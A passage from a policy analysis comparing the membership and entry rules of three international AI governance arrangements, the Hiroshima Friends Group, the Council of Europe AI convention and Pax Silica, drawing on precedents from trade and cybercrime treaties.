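- *Aid.* Money can win over countries that accept a rule's purpose but cannot afford to follow it. It does less for a rich country that wants to keep doing what the rule forbids.
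- *Votes for late joiners.* Votes let newcomers shape later rules. Founders who fear that newcomers will weaken the existing ones can require a large majority for changes, as in the five-state example.
- *Expiry of founders' privileges.* Founders seldom give up power without pressure, and the Basel Committee's founders shared their seats widely only after a financial crisis. An end date in the original text would spare newcomers that fight.

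Powerful members can still win exceptions when privileges expire. Under the GATT, countries could keep older laws that broke some of its rules. The WTO's founders ended this privilege in 1995 but made an exception for the Jones Act, an American law that reserves shipping between US ports for vessels built in the United States.

### How countries join the AI groups

Three AI arrangements that began with limited memberships have very different entry rules.

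| | Hiroshima Friends Group | Council of Europe convention | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Governments that support the G7's process | States that helped draft it, and others by invitation | Partners that the United States considers trusted and useful |
| Who can refuse entry | No published rule | Any party, for states that need an invitation | In practice, the United States |
| Duties for new members | None that are binding | The same as for other parties | None that are binding |
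| Votes for late joiners | None on the G7's code | The same as for other parties | No formal votes for anyone |
| Founders' privileges | The G7 controls the code, with no end date | Few once a state has joined | The United States leads, with no end date |

Japan launched the Hiroshima Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the G7's work on advanced AI, including its code for developers. It began with 49 countries and regions and soon had more than 50. The G7 had already tried open entry with its Climate Club, inviting any country whose ambitions matched the Paris Agreement. C2ES, an American climate research group, warned in 2022 that a club that was too inclusive would end up with weak commitments. The Friends Group runs less of this risk because the code is voluntary and members have no vote on it, but this also means the G7 governments and the EU can change the text without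 the members who endorse it.

The Council of Europe did almost the opposite with its AI convention. It let 57 countries take part in drafting, but others, such as Brazil or India, could join only after the treaty had taken effect, and only if every party agreed to invite them. This differs from what Downs and colleagues recommended, because reluctant states such as the United States could weaken the treaty before they had committed to anything, and restricting entry afterwards cannot reverse that.

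The Council of Europe used similar entry rules for its 2001 convention on cybercrime. About 80 countries have joined, helped by training for police and judges, and later members helped draft a 2022 addition on electronic evidence. Brazil complained for years that it had not helped write the convention but joined in 2022. India made the same complaint and has stayed out. Russia campaigned for a separate UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Equal votes after entry satisfied many outsiders, but not those that cared most about who had written the original text.

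### Joining Pax Silica by invitation

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no criteria for trusted partners and no procedure for joining, voting or leaving. In Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), a transcript of a January event, Jacob Helberg, the American official who created the group, said Washington wanted partners with "unique capabilities" and a "trust but verify" approach, with "pretty strict standards" that he did not list. He added that the United States was involved in all the group's activities, though this might change later.

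The standards seem to depend on what a country supplies. When a journalist asked whether mineral-rich countries with good relations with China, including Kazakhstan, were too uncommitted to join, Helberg thought probably not, because minerals are much less sensitive than chipmaking. That June he announced that Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama would sign, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Different standards for different roles make sense, but applicants need to see the standards to prepare for them.

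Outsiders are also more likely to suspect political motives when membership criteria are unpublished. When Pax Silica launched without India, India's opposition Congress party blamed worsening relations between Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Scroll.in. India joined 18 days after the two governments announced a trade deal, but the United States had announced India's invitation before the deal. The timing therefore made the suspicion look plausible but does not prove that one depended on the other.

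Pax Silica has made better use of observer status. The Netherlands and the EU took part without signing before they joined in June. Helberg said in January that the EU and the United States deeply disagreed about regulating AI but had similar worries about supply chains, so they could cooperate in some areas before the EU joined.

Members receive "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join the groups of companies that the United States is organising to export complete AI systems. Admitting them would give partners a chance to sell AI technology as well as buy it. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as mainly a signal to the rest of the world, because the declaration introduces no new chip policies. Countries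 therefore give up little by joining, and may accept unclear entry rules that they would reject in a binding treaty.

Those rules will matter more if the group's commitments become stricter. In January Helberg said members would need a shared understanding of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. Ten governments had signed the San Francisco Declaration on this in November. All ten had joined Pax Silica by February, but most of the group's members did not sign. Members that sign later may be accepting definitions they did not help write. The ten could reduce this problem by setting a date for all signatories to revise the definitions together, with a two-thirds vote needed for any change.
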